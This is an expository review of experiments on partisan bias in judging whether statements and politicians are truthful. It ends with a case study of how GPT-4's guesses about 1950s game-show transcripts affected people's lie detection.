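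The nine-point difference, from 53% to 62%, multiplies the odds by about 1.45. It is as if people treated a welcome message as evidence of 1.2 to 1 that its source was honest, and an unwelcome message as equally strong evidence against. A small motive, like a small difference in expectation, can move a threshold a long way when d′ is low. If a motive of this strength replaces the prior odds in the formula for the best threshold, a judge with a d′ of 0.57 should have thresholds about 0.65 apart for congruent and incongruent statements. In the fourth experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, where d′ was close to 0.57, the gap was 0.80. The calculation combines different people, topics and tasks, so it cannot establish how much of partisan bias comes from motives.

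### What the neutral questions add

The participants also answered three questions in which their party had no stake. Two asked for the latitude and longitude of the geographic centre of the continental United States, and the third asked them to guess a number between 0 and 100 that a computer would pick at random. The messages had the same form as before.

Without the neutral questions as a baseline, Thaler could not have told whether participants trusted welcome messages too much or unwelcome ones too little. They seem to have done both. Compared with messages on the neutral questions, they rated pro-party messages 3.7 points more likely to be true and anti-party messages 4.8 points less likely. The two figures add up to slightly less than 9.1 because they come from a regression with different adjustments.

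The neutral questions also helped to interpret the odder finding that participants trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, by 6.0 points. A message from Fake News always points away from the correct answer, so a participant who guessed too high reads that the answer is higher still. Thaler predicted this finding, because people whose wishes have already pulled their guesses in one direction should welcome a message that pulls them further that way. But the same result could arise without such wishes if participants had moved their first guesses towards what they thought other people believed. In that case they should also have trusted Fake News more on the neutral questions, and they did not.

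Participants still showed some bias on neutral questions. The published averages imply that they rated messages on these questions about 58% likely to be true, although the messages contained no evidence either way. This looks like truth bias, and it was as strong on questions about the coordinates of a point on the map as on questions about crime or climate change.

The most vulnerable part of the design is the participant's stated median. If she starts with even odds on the two sources, her rating should equal the probability that the answer lies on the side the message points to. She would therefore only have to think the answer about 55% likely to lie on her party's side of her stated guess to produce the whole difference without any motive. Thaler considers whether the second screen might make people rethink the question and move their answer further towards their party's position. He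 found that participants spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). The results also held among those whose guess was exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds, but neither check excludes the possibility.

Anchoring is another possible explanation. A Republican who reads that the murder rate was 54 in 2008 may stay too close to that number and write 56 when his real median is 58. But the questions on climate change, upward mobility and the politics of journalists gave no comparable figure. Eight of the nine political topics produced a clear difference, including at least two of these three, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

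### Teams assigned at random

Thaler cancelled out prior beliefs but had to infer his participants' motives from the party they preferred. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a clean test has to manipulate the motive itself. Experimenters cannot assign party loyalty, but they can put people on a side that did not previously matter to them.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, did this in two experiments with 1,411 American adults in total. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes the procedure. More than 600 participants took what Hubeny calls a "phony personality test", like the quizzes on entertainment websites. It supposedly determined whether they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the assignment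 was random. They then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements favoured Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favoured Greece.

The two teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand, but members had a lower threshold for accepting statements that flattered their own team than for those that flattered the other. Years of watching different news programmes cannot explain the difference, because participants had joined their teams only minutes earlier.

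Few Americans care whether Spain or Greece has more Nobel laureates, so statements about this would normally make good neutral-topic stimuli. But a short quiz gave people a stake in them. Neutrality therefore depends on who the judges are and what the experimenter tells them, as well as on the subject of the statements, which makes it hard to choose neutral topics from a list. An experiment that divided its judges into competing teams could reintroduce the bias it was meant to avoid.

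Random assignment removes differences in knowledge about Spain and Greece, but it might still create different expectations. A participant who thinks she is clever and has just learned that she has a Spanish sort of personality might infer that Spaniards are clever too. She might also guess what the experimenters were looking for and answer accordingly. Both are possible, although the first is already close to motivated reasoning, since it starts from a flattering view of herself.

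The experiments also don't show how much of the bias among real partisans comes from identity. Party loyalty is much stronger than loyalty to a team from a quiz, which suggests a larger motive. But Democrats and Republicans also differ in what they have learned, unlike the members of Team Spain and Team Greece, so the experiments could not capture the effect of that difference however strong the team identities were.

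### Whether people mean what they answer

Both explanations assume that judges answer honestly. But a partisan might know that a statement is false and still call it true out of loyalty, a habit political scientists call cheerleading. This would be neither motivated reasoning nor differential knowledge, because the person's beliefs would not be biased.

Thaler paid participants for accurate ratings, but his scoring rule gave them little incentive to avoid small departures from honesty. Ratings earned up to 100 points towards the chance of a $10 bonus, and a participant who shifted a rating five percentage points away from her real belief would lose a quarter of a point on average. His better evidence comes from half of the participants, who could revise their numerical guess after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow pro-party messages than anti-party ones. Thaler argues that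 cheerleaders would have had no reason to do so, because they would already have given the answer they liked in their first guess. A cheerleader who wanted to seem consistent might still have moved the second guess to match the rating, but this seems less likely.

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024, *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*) tested for insincerity by offering more money for accuracy. They took 20 politically charged journal findings that most people would not have heard of, wrote each as a tweet-length message, and altered half to contradict the research. In three experiments, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives were asked to "share" each message they believed and "discard" each one they did not.

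In the first experiment, some participants received a flat fee, and others also gained $0.10 for each correct decision and lost $0.10 for each mistake. People accepted messages that suited their side more often than messages that didn't, and these payments reduced that gap by 33.5%. The second experiment raised the stakes to $1.50 each way, but the gap shrank by only 21.6%. If most participants had been misreporting their beliefs to favor their side, payments fifteen times as large should have made more of them stop.

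The percentages from the second experiment can be turned into approximate thresholds.

| Payment | Congruent: true accepted | Congruent: false accepted | Incongruent: true accepted | Incongruent: false accepted | Gap between thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 63% | 51% | 33% | 20% | 0.82 |
| $1.50 gained or lost per decision | 64% | 45% | 39% | 23% | 0.64 |

Even with $1.50 at stake, participants accepted false messages that suited them more often than true ones that didn't.

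In the third experiment, Stein and colleagues tested whether participants were unsure about most messages and used ideology to decide. Discarding a message neither earned nor lost anything. When wrongly accepting a message cost three times as much as correctly accepting one earned, an unsure participant should have discarded nearly everything. A substantial partisan difference remained, which Stein and colleagues take as a sign that participants were confident in many of their answers.

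Some earlier research found much larger effects of payment. Nieman Lab describes a 2015 paper in which Democrats and Republicans answered questions about the economy under past presidents. An incentive worth about 17 cents per correct answer cut the difference between the parties by more than half. Stein and colleagues suggest that payment has more effect when the facts have been in the news, because some people know the uncomfortable answer and will give it for money. They have no such knowledge when a claim is new to them. Lie detection experiments are usually more like this second case, since judges rarely know whether the stimulus is true. Paying judges for accuracy is still sensible, but it probably won't remove most of the bias.

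A sincere answer can come from a wish or from a prior belief, and these experiments do not show which. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the new messages by related claims they had met before or by sources they trusted. Besides discouraging pretence, money might make people think more carefully, or lead them to answer as they expect social scientists would, whatever they believe themselves.

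### Prior beliefs in everyday judgement

Outside the laboratory, people rely heavily on what they already believe. For *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 38 Australians to keep a diary in the week before the 2025 federal election. Each day, participants sent in political misinformation they had come across and explained why they considered it misinformation, submitting 254 examples in total.

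Participants' most common reason was that a claim contradicted what they knew or had experienced, which made up 60 of the 214 reasons coded (28%). Perceived bias came next, at 22%. Participants had checked an outside source or asked somebody they trusted in only 4% of cases. They were surest of their verdict when a claim conflicted with their existing knowledge. One participant dismissed a television advertisement as a scare tactic because they believed the Labor government had managed the economy well. The advertisement cited figures that disposable income had fallen further in Australia than in other rich countries, and a professional fact-checker found them correct.

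Park and colleagues report a fact-checking verdict for 156 examples, of which 37% were true and only 10% were false. These figures make the diarists look worse than they were, because the fact-checker classed another half of the examples as misleading, unsupported by evidence or missing context, and many people would call such claims misinformation. The task also encouraged overreach, because participants received a daily reminder to find something.

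Park and colleagues conclude that a person's partisan worldview determines what they perceive as misinformation. But Ben could also give "it contradicts what I know" as his reason for doubting the commentator. The diaries do not show whether the participant who defended Labor's record wanted it to be good or had simply heard that it was. They are better evidence of how often judges base their verdicts on something other than the statement itself.

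### How far prior beliefs can go as an explanation

Together, the objections to particular experiments form a general account of partisan disagreement that doesn't rely on motives, which Williams presents sympathetically before arguing against it. On this account, almost nobody can check for themselves whether a policy worked or how the climate is changing. People have to trust others, and it makes sense to trust those who have seemed right in the past, who usually share their views. Supporters of different parties therefore hear different facts from different sources, and they judge whether new statements are plausible by what they already believe. Even if they all care only about the truth, their beliefs can move further apart after they see the same mixed evidence. Careless mistakes and belief bias may add to the disagreement.

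This account also predicts that partisans will change their minds when they meet good evidence from a source they can accept, and they often do. Williams cites a growing body of research in which people revised strongly held political beliefs, even when the evidence reflected badly on their own side. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, which concerns Obama and his health care law, reports a similar finding. People who believed only what they wished would be harder to persuade, but Kunda's account of motivated reasoning also allows for persuasion by strong evidence.

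Prior beliefs explain the older experiments at least as well as motives do, so it seems right to stop treating those experiments as proof of motivated reasoning. The newer experiments are harder to explain this way. To explain Thaler's results, we would have to assume that people understate their real beliefs in a way that happens to line up with their party on topic after topic, but not on neutral questions. To explain those of Hubeny and colleagues, we would need a different assumption, such as that people drew conclusions about Spain from a personality quiz. A preference for one's own side explains both sets of results. Williams argues that an inventive enough critic can always think of beliefs that would make a biased answer rational, so researchers should also ask which theory is simpler and explains more. He favours motives, and suggests that party supporters unconsciously act as press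 secretaries for their side.

It is reasonable to think that both wishes and prior beliefs affect political judgements, but nobody has a good estimate of how much each contributes. Researchers who want to change people's minds need that estimate, because better information would help with prior beliefs but not with wishes. It matters less for measuring lie detection, because a good neutral topic has to avoid both anyway. The random number in Thaler's experiment does so almost perfectly, since participants could not know anything about it and had no reason to want it to be high or low. People may know the latitude of the centre of the United States, but Democrats and Republicans have no obvious reason to hold different beliefs about it.

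When the stimulus is a politician speaking, judges also bring beliefs about the speaker. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* describes how a Bayesian should treat a political source with a known leaning, and people's judgements in two studies broadly followed its predictions. Sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own leaning. A judge can therefore reasonably discount a politician's praise for their own party's record, but this reason applies equally to both parties. A judge who discounts such praise only when it comes from the other side must also think that the other side's politicians are less honest. She may have learned this from experience, or she may just want to believe it.

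## Partisan bias in judging whether politicians lie

When supporters of rival parties disagree about whether a politician is lying, they may be reacting to the politician's party, to the claim itself, or to both. In *Political Lie Detection*, Woon (2017) tried to separate these by showing people real political statements with or without the speaker's name. Other researchers have used filmed interviews and invented politicians. Nearly all of these experiments found some partisan bias, but it ranged from slight to about as strong as the effect of whether the statement was true.

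### Real statements, with and without the speaker

Woon used 70 statements by 28 American politicians, half from each party. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated each statement on a six-point scale from True down to "Pants on Fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods. The statements covered subjects such as taxes, health care and war, and Woon left out personal attacks and anything that might identify the speaker. One true statement was Hillary Clinton's claim that top hedge fund managers make more money than all the country's kindergarten teachers combined. The Republican congressman Peter King got a Pants on Fire rating for claiming that the CIA's interrogation programme had left nobody with lasting injuries.

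The study surveyed 184, 221 and 791 people online in three waves in 2016 and 2017. Each respondent judged 20 statements, answering "true", "false" or "not sure" in the first two waves and using a seven-point scale in the third. Some respondents saw only the statement, while others also saw the speaker's name, party and office.

Across all conditions, respondents called 58.5% of the true statements true, but also 39.6% of the false ones. Excluding "not sure" answers gives a d′ of about 0.58 and a c of about −0.27, which means a modest ability to tell true from false and a moderate truth bias. Respondents did best on statements at the two extremes, True and Pants on Fire. Woon scored each answer as 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unsure. With the speaker hidden, True statements averaged 0.62, 0.68 and 0.33 in the three waves, and Pants on Fire statements averaged −0.32, −0.44 and −0.16.

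Woon attributes this success to combining many people's judgments. If a fifth of respondents know the answer and the rest guess, the average will lean towards the correct answer even though most individuals do no better than chance. The averages therefore don't show that a typical voter can recognise a political falsehood.

To measure the effect of party, Woon modeled respondents' ratings using each statement's PolitiFact rating, whether the speaker and respondent shared a party, and whether the respondent saw the speaker's name. The table shows the party gap for a statement halfway along PolitiFact's scale, calculated from the published coefficients. It also compares partisans' predicted ratings of their own side's worst falsehoods and the other side's fully true statements. Respondents' ratings run from −1 to 1 in the first two waves and from −3 to 3 in the third.

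| Wave | Speaker | Party gap | Own side, Pants on Fire | Other side, True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| 1 | Named | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Hidden | 0.33 | −0.21 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Named | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Hidden | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Named | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

(Woon's text gives the hidden-speaker gap in the third wave as 0.59, but the coefficients add up to 0.35.)

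Naming the speaker roughly doubled the party gap in the first two waves and nearly tripled it in the third. Woon concludes that names polarise ratings but do little to weaken the link between ratings and truth. This holds within each party's statements, since partisans still rated the true ones above the false ones. But in the third wave, respondents who saw the names rated their own party's most ridiculous falsehoods about as true as the other party's fully accurate statements. Respondents who saw no names rated the accurate statements almost a full point higher than the falsehoods.

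Woon makes an exception for four very polarising speakers, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, who made about half of the statements. Ratings of their statements tracked the truth less closely, especially among supporters of the other party. The same was true when the names were hidden, even though respondents were no better at recognising these speakers than the others. Some of the effect may therefore come from what the four said rather than how people feel about them.

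Before rating a statement, each respondent had to identify the issue it concerned. Woon included this step partly to discourage motivated reasoning, so the gaps might have been larger without it.

### What a statement gives away

Party still affected ratings when respondents did not know who was speaking. To find out why, Woon asked a separate group in the second and third waves to guess the speaker's party and name before rating each statement. On average, 56% guessed the party correctly and 21% the name. A majority recognised the speaker of only six statements, five by Trump and one by Sanders.

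The figure of 56% makes the statements look less partisan than they were. Most second-wave statements were recognisably Democratic or Republican. In the third wave, several Republican statements sounded Democratic to most respondents, so they guessed the wrong party. For example, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had said that the top 1% were earning their highest share of national income since 1928, which could easily pass for a Democratic claim. Someone who likes Democratic-sounding claims will like this one too if they don't know who made it.

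Woon used the guesses to measure how Democratic each statement sounded and added this measure to the model. The party gap for hidden speakers almost disappeared, falling from 0.33 to −0.06 in the second wave and from 0.35 to 0.09 in the third. Respondents seem to have picked up on the statements' slant and judged them accordingly. In the second wave, respondents from both parties favoured statements that sounded like their own side. In the third, Democrats still did, but Republicans showed no clear preference. Woon had not planned this analysis, so it is more tentative than the main results. It also can't separate motivated reasoning from differences in what respondents knew.

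Although Woon had used 35 statements from each party, the guesses also showed that statements that sounded Democratic tended to have better PolitiFact ratings. A Democrat who approved of them for partisan reasons would therefore have appeared able to tell true statements from false ones. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of truth from 0.49 to 0.39 in the second wave and from 0.74 to 0.56 in the third.

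A cleaner test would use pairs of statements in which a Democrat and a Republican make nearly the same claim. Woon looked for such pairs, starting with 1,110 statements from June 2016 to August 2017. Only 108 were usable, because the rest lacked policy content, named people, attacked somebody or sounded too much like Trump. Research assistants searched the 108 and found four pairs of statements from opposing parties on the same issue with the same PolitiFact rating.

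The small number of pairs is not surprising, because Democratic and Republican politicians emphasise different issues and usually want to make opposite points when they discuss the same one. The two statements in each pair also had to have the same rating, out of six possible ratings. All four pairs were rated Mostly True or Half True, so they included no clear falsehoods to detect. Woon could have created more pairs by attributing Clinton's statements to Trump and Trump's to Clinton, but rejected this as deceptive and unrealistic.

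### Expecting dishonesty from the other side

Naming a speaker can change a judgement because people have opinions about that speaker's honesty. In *Would I lie to you?*, Prike, Reason and colleagues (2023) asked British participants what percentage of a politician's everyday claims were inaccurate. Participants gave higher figures for politicians from the party they opposed. That expectation would be enough to raise their threshold for believing the other side's claims.

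The researchers chose four members of parliament who covered every combination of party and position on Brexit: Jess Phillips (Labour, remain), Kate Hoey (Labour, leave), Nick Boles (Conservative, remain) and Chris Grayling (Conservative, leave). In two experiments, with 248 and 222 people, participants rated true and false statements that these politicians had really made. Party and Brexit allegiance both affected responses, but party had a much stronger effect. Because there was only one politician for each combination, some of the difference may reflect opinions of these four individuals. The first experiment also didn't tell participants where the politicians stood on Brexit, which biased the comparison towards party.

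After each rating, participants read a fact-check and rated the statement again. They came to believe the false statements less and the true ones more, even when the politician was from their own party. They also became less willing to vote for their own party's politicians. Partisans can evidently accept that someone on their side was wrong when the correction is specific and comes right after the claim.

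Feelings about individual politicians matter as well as party. In Woon's third wave, the more respondents liked a politician, the truer they found that politician's statements, and the relationship was three times as strong when they could see the politician's name (0.24 against 0.08). However, respondents reported their liking after judging the statements, so a few implausible claims might have lowered their opinion of the speaker.

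### Answers and evasions on video

Political interviews are closer to the usual lie detection experiment, because judges can watch the speaker. In one experiment, 618 American partisans watched a news interview with a politician labelled as a Democrat or a Republican, who either answered every question or deceptively dodged one. Participants found him more deceptive when he belonged to the other party, whether or not he had dodged a question, but they still largely showed a truth bias.

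If a politician's opponents are suspicious regardless of what the politician did, they have a lower threshold for suspecting deception. They would therefore seem better than supporters at detecting lies in an experiment that showed only dodges, and worse in one that showed only full answers.

Partisanship may also affect what viewers notice. A dodge works if the reply sounds like an answer, and participants considered the replies more relevant when the politician was from their own party. In a smaller experiment with 202 people, viewers who did not identify with the politician were the ones who recognised the deception from the irrelevance of his reply. If allies don't notice that a question has gone unanswered, they become less sensitive to deception as well as lowering their threshold for believing the politician.

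Clementson and Xie (2020), in *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*, used accusations by journalists to test truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. They showed 125 Democrats and 125 Republicans an interview in which a Fox News journalist did or did not accuse a liberal of deception, or a CNN journalist did or did not accuse a conservative. As the theory predicts, suspicion led viewers to become distrustful and see the politician's message as deceptive. Party loyalty also influenced how deceptive viewers thought the politician was, but they reacted in much the same way whether or not the accusation came from an outlet on their own side.

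This last result is hard to interpret because each outlet accused only a politician from the opposing side. Viewers could reasonably discount such an accusation as predictable. An accusation by Fox News against a conservative would be stronger evidence, and viewers might respond to it differently.

Other interview experiments varied whether a journalist's accusation of evasion was accurate. Voters seemed unable to tell, and relied on the politician's demeanour rather than his words. They did the same when the politician honestly rebutted a dishonest journalist. Since demeanour is a poor guide to lying, partisanship could strongly influence these judgments.

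### When the story settles that the claim is false

Researchers can hold a claim constant by inventing the politician who makes it. Two preregistered experiments did this with 400 and 640 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant read six short stories in which a fictional representative deceived an interviewer. The stories were identical except for the representative's party, which was Democratic for some participants and Republican for others.

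The claims concerned subjects such as unemployment, economic growth and taxes, and the researchers worded them so that either party could plausibly have made them. They called these topics ideologically neutral, meaning that the claims themselves did not favour one party. Any difference between the parties therefore had to come from the politician's party label. Lie detection researchers usually need topics that are neutral in a broader sense, since many people care about taxes.

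Some participants read outright lies, while others read deceptive implicatures, which are literally true statements that lead the listener to a false conclusion. For example, when an interviewer asked Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, he replied that there "is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended by then, so his words were accurate, but they implied that it had never existed.

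Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the politician had lied. They agreed more when he belonged to the other party, but the difference was small, and participants from both parties still tended to say that their own party's politicians had lied. In the experiment with 400 people, the bias was statistically significant only for implicatures, though it was not significantly larger for implicatures than for outright lies. In the experiment with 640 people, it was significant for both.

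Several features of the design help to explain why the bias was so small. The stories established that the claim was false or misleading and that the politician meant to deceive, so a loyal reader could not argue that he was right or had made an honest mistake. The politicians were also invented, so readers had no existing opinions of them as individuals. Ratings of opponents' outright lies were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for bias to raise them. This explanation works less well for implicatures, which got lower ratings overall but still produced only a small bias.

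In the experiment with 400 people, participants rated how moral the politician's behaviour was before deciding whether he had lied. The researchers wanted to let them express blame first, so that they would not use the word "lie" just to condemn him. But the bias was also small in the later experiment, which left out the moral rating.

### How biased people think others are

The 640 participants in the later experiment also predicted how typical Democrats and Republicans would answer. The next table shows the bias they expected, measured as the difference between ratings of the two parties' politicians in standard deviations (d). By convention, a d of 0.8 is large.

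| Who made the prediction | Whose bias they predicted | Implicatures | Outright lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 2.41 | 1.51 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| Democrats | Democrats | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Republicans | Republicans | 1.28 | 1.01 |

People on each side expected their opponents to excuse politicians from their own party and condemn those from the other. For implicatures, they expected opponents to say that a politician had lied only if he came from the other party. The actual differences were small in every case.

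Participants also expected a lot of bias from their own party. For outright lies, Republicans predicted nearly as much bias from fellow Republicans as from Democrats. Dislike of the other party can't explain this, so part of the error probably comes from a general tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. The procedure may have added to the error, because participants answered the same questions three times, once as themselves, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican, and may have assumed that the answers were supposed to differ.

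Researchers choosing stimuli could make the same mistake. A topic that seems certain to divide the parties might produce little bias in people's judgments, and researchers can only find out by testing it on them.

### Excusing a falsehood, or defending it

Partisans who accept that a politician said something false can still disagree about whether he did so intentionally and whether doing so was wrong. Galak and Critcher measured these disagreements separately in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why* (2022). Carnegie Mellon University summarises their five studies.

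In the first set of experiments, 1,839 people read what looked like a web page from the *Albuquerque Journal*. It reported that Steve Wooley, a fictional New Mexico legislator described as either a Democrat or a Republican, had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers. The article cited evidence against the claim and said that Wooley had not returned calls about it. Participants then used a scale from −3 to 3 to rate how likely the claim was to be true, how likely Wooley was to believe it, and whether he was justified in making it.

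Two further experiments, with 746 people, covered gun control and affirmative action. Some participants read about a false policy claim and others about a personal falsehood, in which Wooley invented a detail of his past to suggest a connection to the issue. Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of a politician falsely claiming to have once worked for the minimum wage.

The table shows gaps, calculated from the published coefficients, between moderately right-leaning and equally left-leaning people, averaged over the Democratic and Republican versions of Wooley. A positive gap means people were kinder to their own side.

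| Question | Policy claims, first set | Policy claims, later set | Personal claims, later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Did he believe it? | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Was he justified? | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The second row leaves out differences that follow from the answers about truth, and the third leaves out differences that follow from both earlier answers.

Partisans disagreed most about whether the policy claims were true, even though they had all just read a fact-check. They disagreed much less about whether Wooley believed what he said. On average, participants accepted that his claims were false but leaned towards thinking he believed them, so counting every "false" answer as an accusation of lying would have overestimated how many people thought he was dishonest.

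Galak and Critcher were most interested in the gap in the last row. They think a false policy claim can look like loyalty to the party's cause. In an experiment with 713 people, partisans were more forgiving of their own side's falsehoods if they thought Wooley's party could trust him more than the other party could. People who saw him as less of a loyalist showed no reliable partisan difference. Partisans were also less forgiving of falsehoods meant to stop eligible people from voting, even though such falsehoods could help their party.

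The statistical adjustment may not have removed all of the disagreement about facts, because each excuse was measured with a single question, which captures belief only roughly. If a supporter was more convinced that a claim was true than her answer indicated, the remaining disagreement about facts would look like disagreement about what is justified. This could also help explain why the gap was small for personal falsehoods, where partisans barely disagreed about the facts.

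### Why the bias is sometimes small and sometimes large

Much of the variation in partisan bias seems to depend on whether judges have to work out if the claim is true. Woon's respondents had to do so without help, and the party gap was substantial. Galak and Critcher provided a fact-check, but participants could reject it, and many apparently did when it contradicted their own side. The stories about taxes and unemployment made clear that the claim was false, and only a small bias remained. Partisans seem to disagree more about the facts than about what counts as a lie.

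This may also explain why implicatures did not reliably produce more bias than outright lies, even though psychologists often find more bias in ambiguous situations. An implicature is more ambiguous than an outright lie because one can point to the literal words or to what they suggest. But readers of those stories knew what had happened and were unsure only about whether to use the word "lie". Viewers of the interviews had to decide for themselves whether the politician had evaded a question, which left more room for partisan bias.

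A statement can be partisan because of its speaker or its content, and most policy statements are partisan in both ways. In one of Galak and Critcher's experiments, the Democratic Wooley exaggerated by saying that raising the minimum wage always reduces unemployment, while the Republican Wooley said that it always increases it. A conservative who believed only the second claim could be favouring a Republican, an economic theory or both. When Wooley lied about his own life instead, the party label was still there but nearly all of the party gap disappeared. The label on an unknown politician therefore has little effect by itself. Well-known politicians are different because they have reputations, and people have built up feelings about them over years.

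The wording of the question can also affect how much partisan bias a study finds. The Society Pages' *Fact and Fiction in American Politics and When It Doesn't Matter* (2024) describes research by Minjae Kim and colleagues in which Americans in both parties tended to support untrue statements by their own politicians even after learning of the fact-check. Someone who likes the policy a false claim serves may support the claim without believing it. Asking participants whether they support a claim can therefore reveal strong partisanship among people who would give similar answers about whether it is true.

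Partisan bias was small in the stories, but it could be much larger in lie detection research. When judges already know that a politician is lying, their answers show how they use the word "lie", not how well they detect lies. To measure that skill, researchers have to leave judges unsure of the truth, which gives partisan bias much more opportunity to affect their answers. Claims about a speaker's own life may avoid much of this bias, as the claims Wooley invented about his past suggest, though participants had read a fact-check of those too.

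## A case in detail: game-show transcripts in a study of AI advice

If lies concern something judges don't care about, the judges can be unsure of the truth without partisan bias affecting their answers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) studied whether advice from an AI system helps people detect lies. To limit such bias, they took the lies from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television game show. They argue that the show's transcripts consistently deal with neutral topics, which should "mitigate, if not entirely bypass, the influence of strong prior beliefs".

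### Three people with one biography

In each session of the show, three contestants claimed to be the same person. The host read out an affidavit, a sworn statement of facts about that person, and four panellists, mostly entertainers, questioned the contestants. The real person had to answer truthfully, while the two impostors could make things up. Each panellist then voted for the contestant they believed. The contestants shared $250 for every wrong vote, so if all four votes were wrong, each received about $333, worth roughly $3,500 in 2024.

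One affidavit came from William Hackett, an army captain who had climbed the highest mountains on five continents. The panel asked all three contestants claiming to be Hackett how high Mount Whitney is. Number One answered 14,496 feet, Number Two 14,400 and Number Three 20,000. The mountain is about 14,500 feet high, so a reader who knows some geography will suspect Number Three, and probably has no motive to resist that conclusion.

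In most lie detection experiments, honest senders want judges to believe them. In this game, the real contestant couldn't lie but still gained by fooling the panel, because the contestants shared the money equally. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, analysed 150 sessions and describe half-truths as a prominent strategy for the real contestant. In one session, a panellist asked the real contestant, a swimmer, about the boat she took to England. She replied that she hadn't gone by boat because she gets seasick, but didn't say how she got there. All four panellists voted for someone else. A judge who expects honest people to give fuller answers could easily make the same mistake. Bhattacharya and colleagues did at least warn their participants that all three contestants were trying to deceive the questioner.

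### How the researchers chose the transcripts

Bhattacharya and colleagues used the first season, which ran from 1956 to 1959, because later seasons were less structured and sometimes paid contestants nothing. They downloaded 385 of its 429 sessions from YouTube, leaving out those with poor recordings or an unusual format. They picked 195 of the 385 at random, transcribed them with speech recognition software and corrected the errors by hand.

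Next they removed sessions in which at least three panellists said that something they had seen or heard, such as a suntan or an accent, had influenced their vote. They also removed sessions in which the panellists' reasons were unclear or missing. This left 132 transcripts. Finally, they swapped the contestants' numbers, so that anyone who remembered a session or found it online could not copy the answer.

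The researchers checked that the text of the transcripts contained useful clues, but none of these steps concerned the topics, which they assumed were neutral. Most of them probably were, since the contestants included human cannonballs, mountain climbers and beauty pageant winners. But a sample screen from the experiment shows the transcript for Hazel Abel, a former United States senator from Nebraska and the American Mother of the Year for 1957. The panel asked one of the three contestants claiming to be Abel whether women faced discrimination in the Senate, and another what advice she had for career women who are also mothers. Many people today have strong opinions on both subjects.

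### Good advice and bad advice

The advice came from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It picked the right contestant in 74 of the 132 transcripts, or 56%, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers used its answers to create three advisers, each with its own set of five transcripts. GPT-4 had been right about one, two and three transcripts in these sets, so the advisers were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time.

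The 545 participants, all Americans recruited online, each read one set of transcripts and guessed who the real person was in each. They then saw the AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. About half first learned how often the AI had been right, while the others knew only that an AI had made the guesses. Each participant earned $3 if their final guess on one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

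| Adviser right | Its accuracy | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Switched to the AI's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hidden | 30.1% | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| 20% | Disclosed | 25.5% | 25.1% | 13.6% |
| 40% | Hidden | 39.8% | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| 40% | Disclosed | 41.8% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| 60% | Hidden | 37.4% | 47.9% | 24.9% |
| 60% | Disclosed | 36.2% | 46.2% | 22.9% |

Overall, participants got 35.1% right before the advice, slightly better than chance. Their average confidence in their answers was about 62%, so they greatly overestimated their ability.

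The best adviser raised participants' accuracy by about ten percentage points, whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The worst adviser lowered it by 4.6 points when its accuracy was hidden, but made almost no difference when participants knew its accuracy. (The paper's text describes a rise of 0.4 points in the second case, but the published rates show a fall of 0.4.) Neither change with the 40% adviser was statistically significant.

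Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this pattern to what people expected of the AI. Participants who didn't know its accuracy typically thought it had got three out of five right, whichever adviser they had. Disclosure therefore showed them that the two weaker advisers were less accurate than they had thought, but confirmed what they already thought about the best one. People who expected more of the AI also switched more often, by about four percentage points for each extra transcript they thought it had got right.

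Participants could also do little with this information, because they could only keep their guess or switch, and couldn't pick the third contestant. Someone whose guess matched the 20% adviser's might reasonably have wanted to abandon it, but couldn't.

### Each adviser came with different transcripts

Before seeing the advice, participants got 28% right on the transcripts for the 20% adviser, 41% on those for the 40% adviser and 37% on those for the 60% adviser. The researchers assigned people to the sets at random, so these differences probably come from the transcripts. The transcripts on which GPT-4 did worst also misled people, who scored below chance on them. Participants don't seem to have noticed that the sets differed, since they rated all three almost equally difficult, at 2.1 to 2.2 on a three-point scale.

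Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know beforehand whether the sets would be equally difficult. Hazra and Majumder report that difficulty varied little between sessions for the show's panel, but the panellists could see and hear the contestants, which people reading transcripts can't do.

Comparisons between advisers therefore mix the quality of the advice with the difficulty of the transcripts. Someone who always followed the 20% adviser would have lost only about eight percentage points, because people did badly on those transcripts anyway. On the 40% adviser's transcripts, they would have lost 21 points by following equally bad advice, so the experiment may understate how much harm a bad adviser can do.

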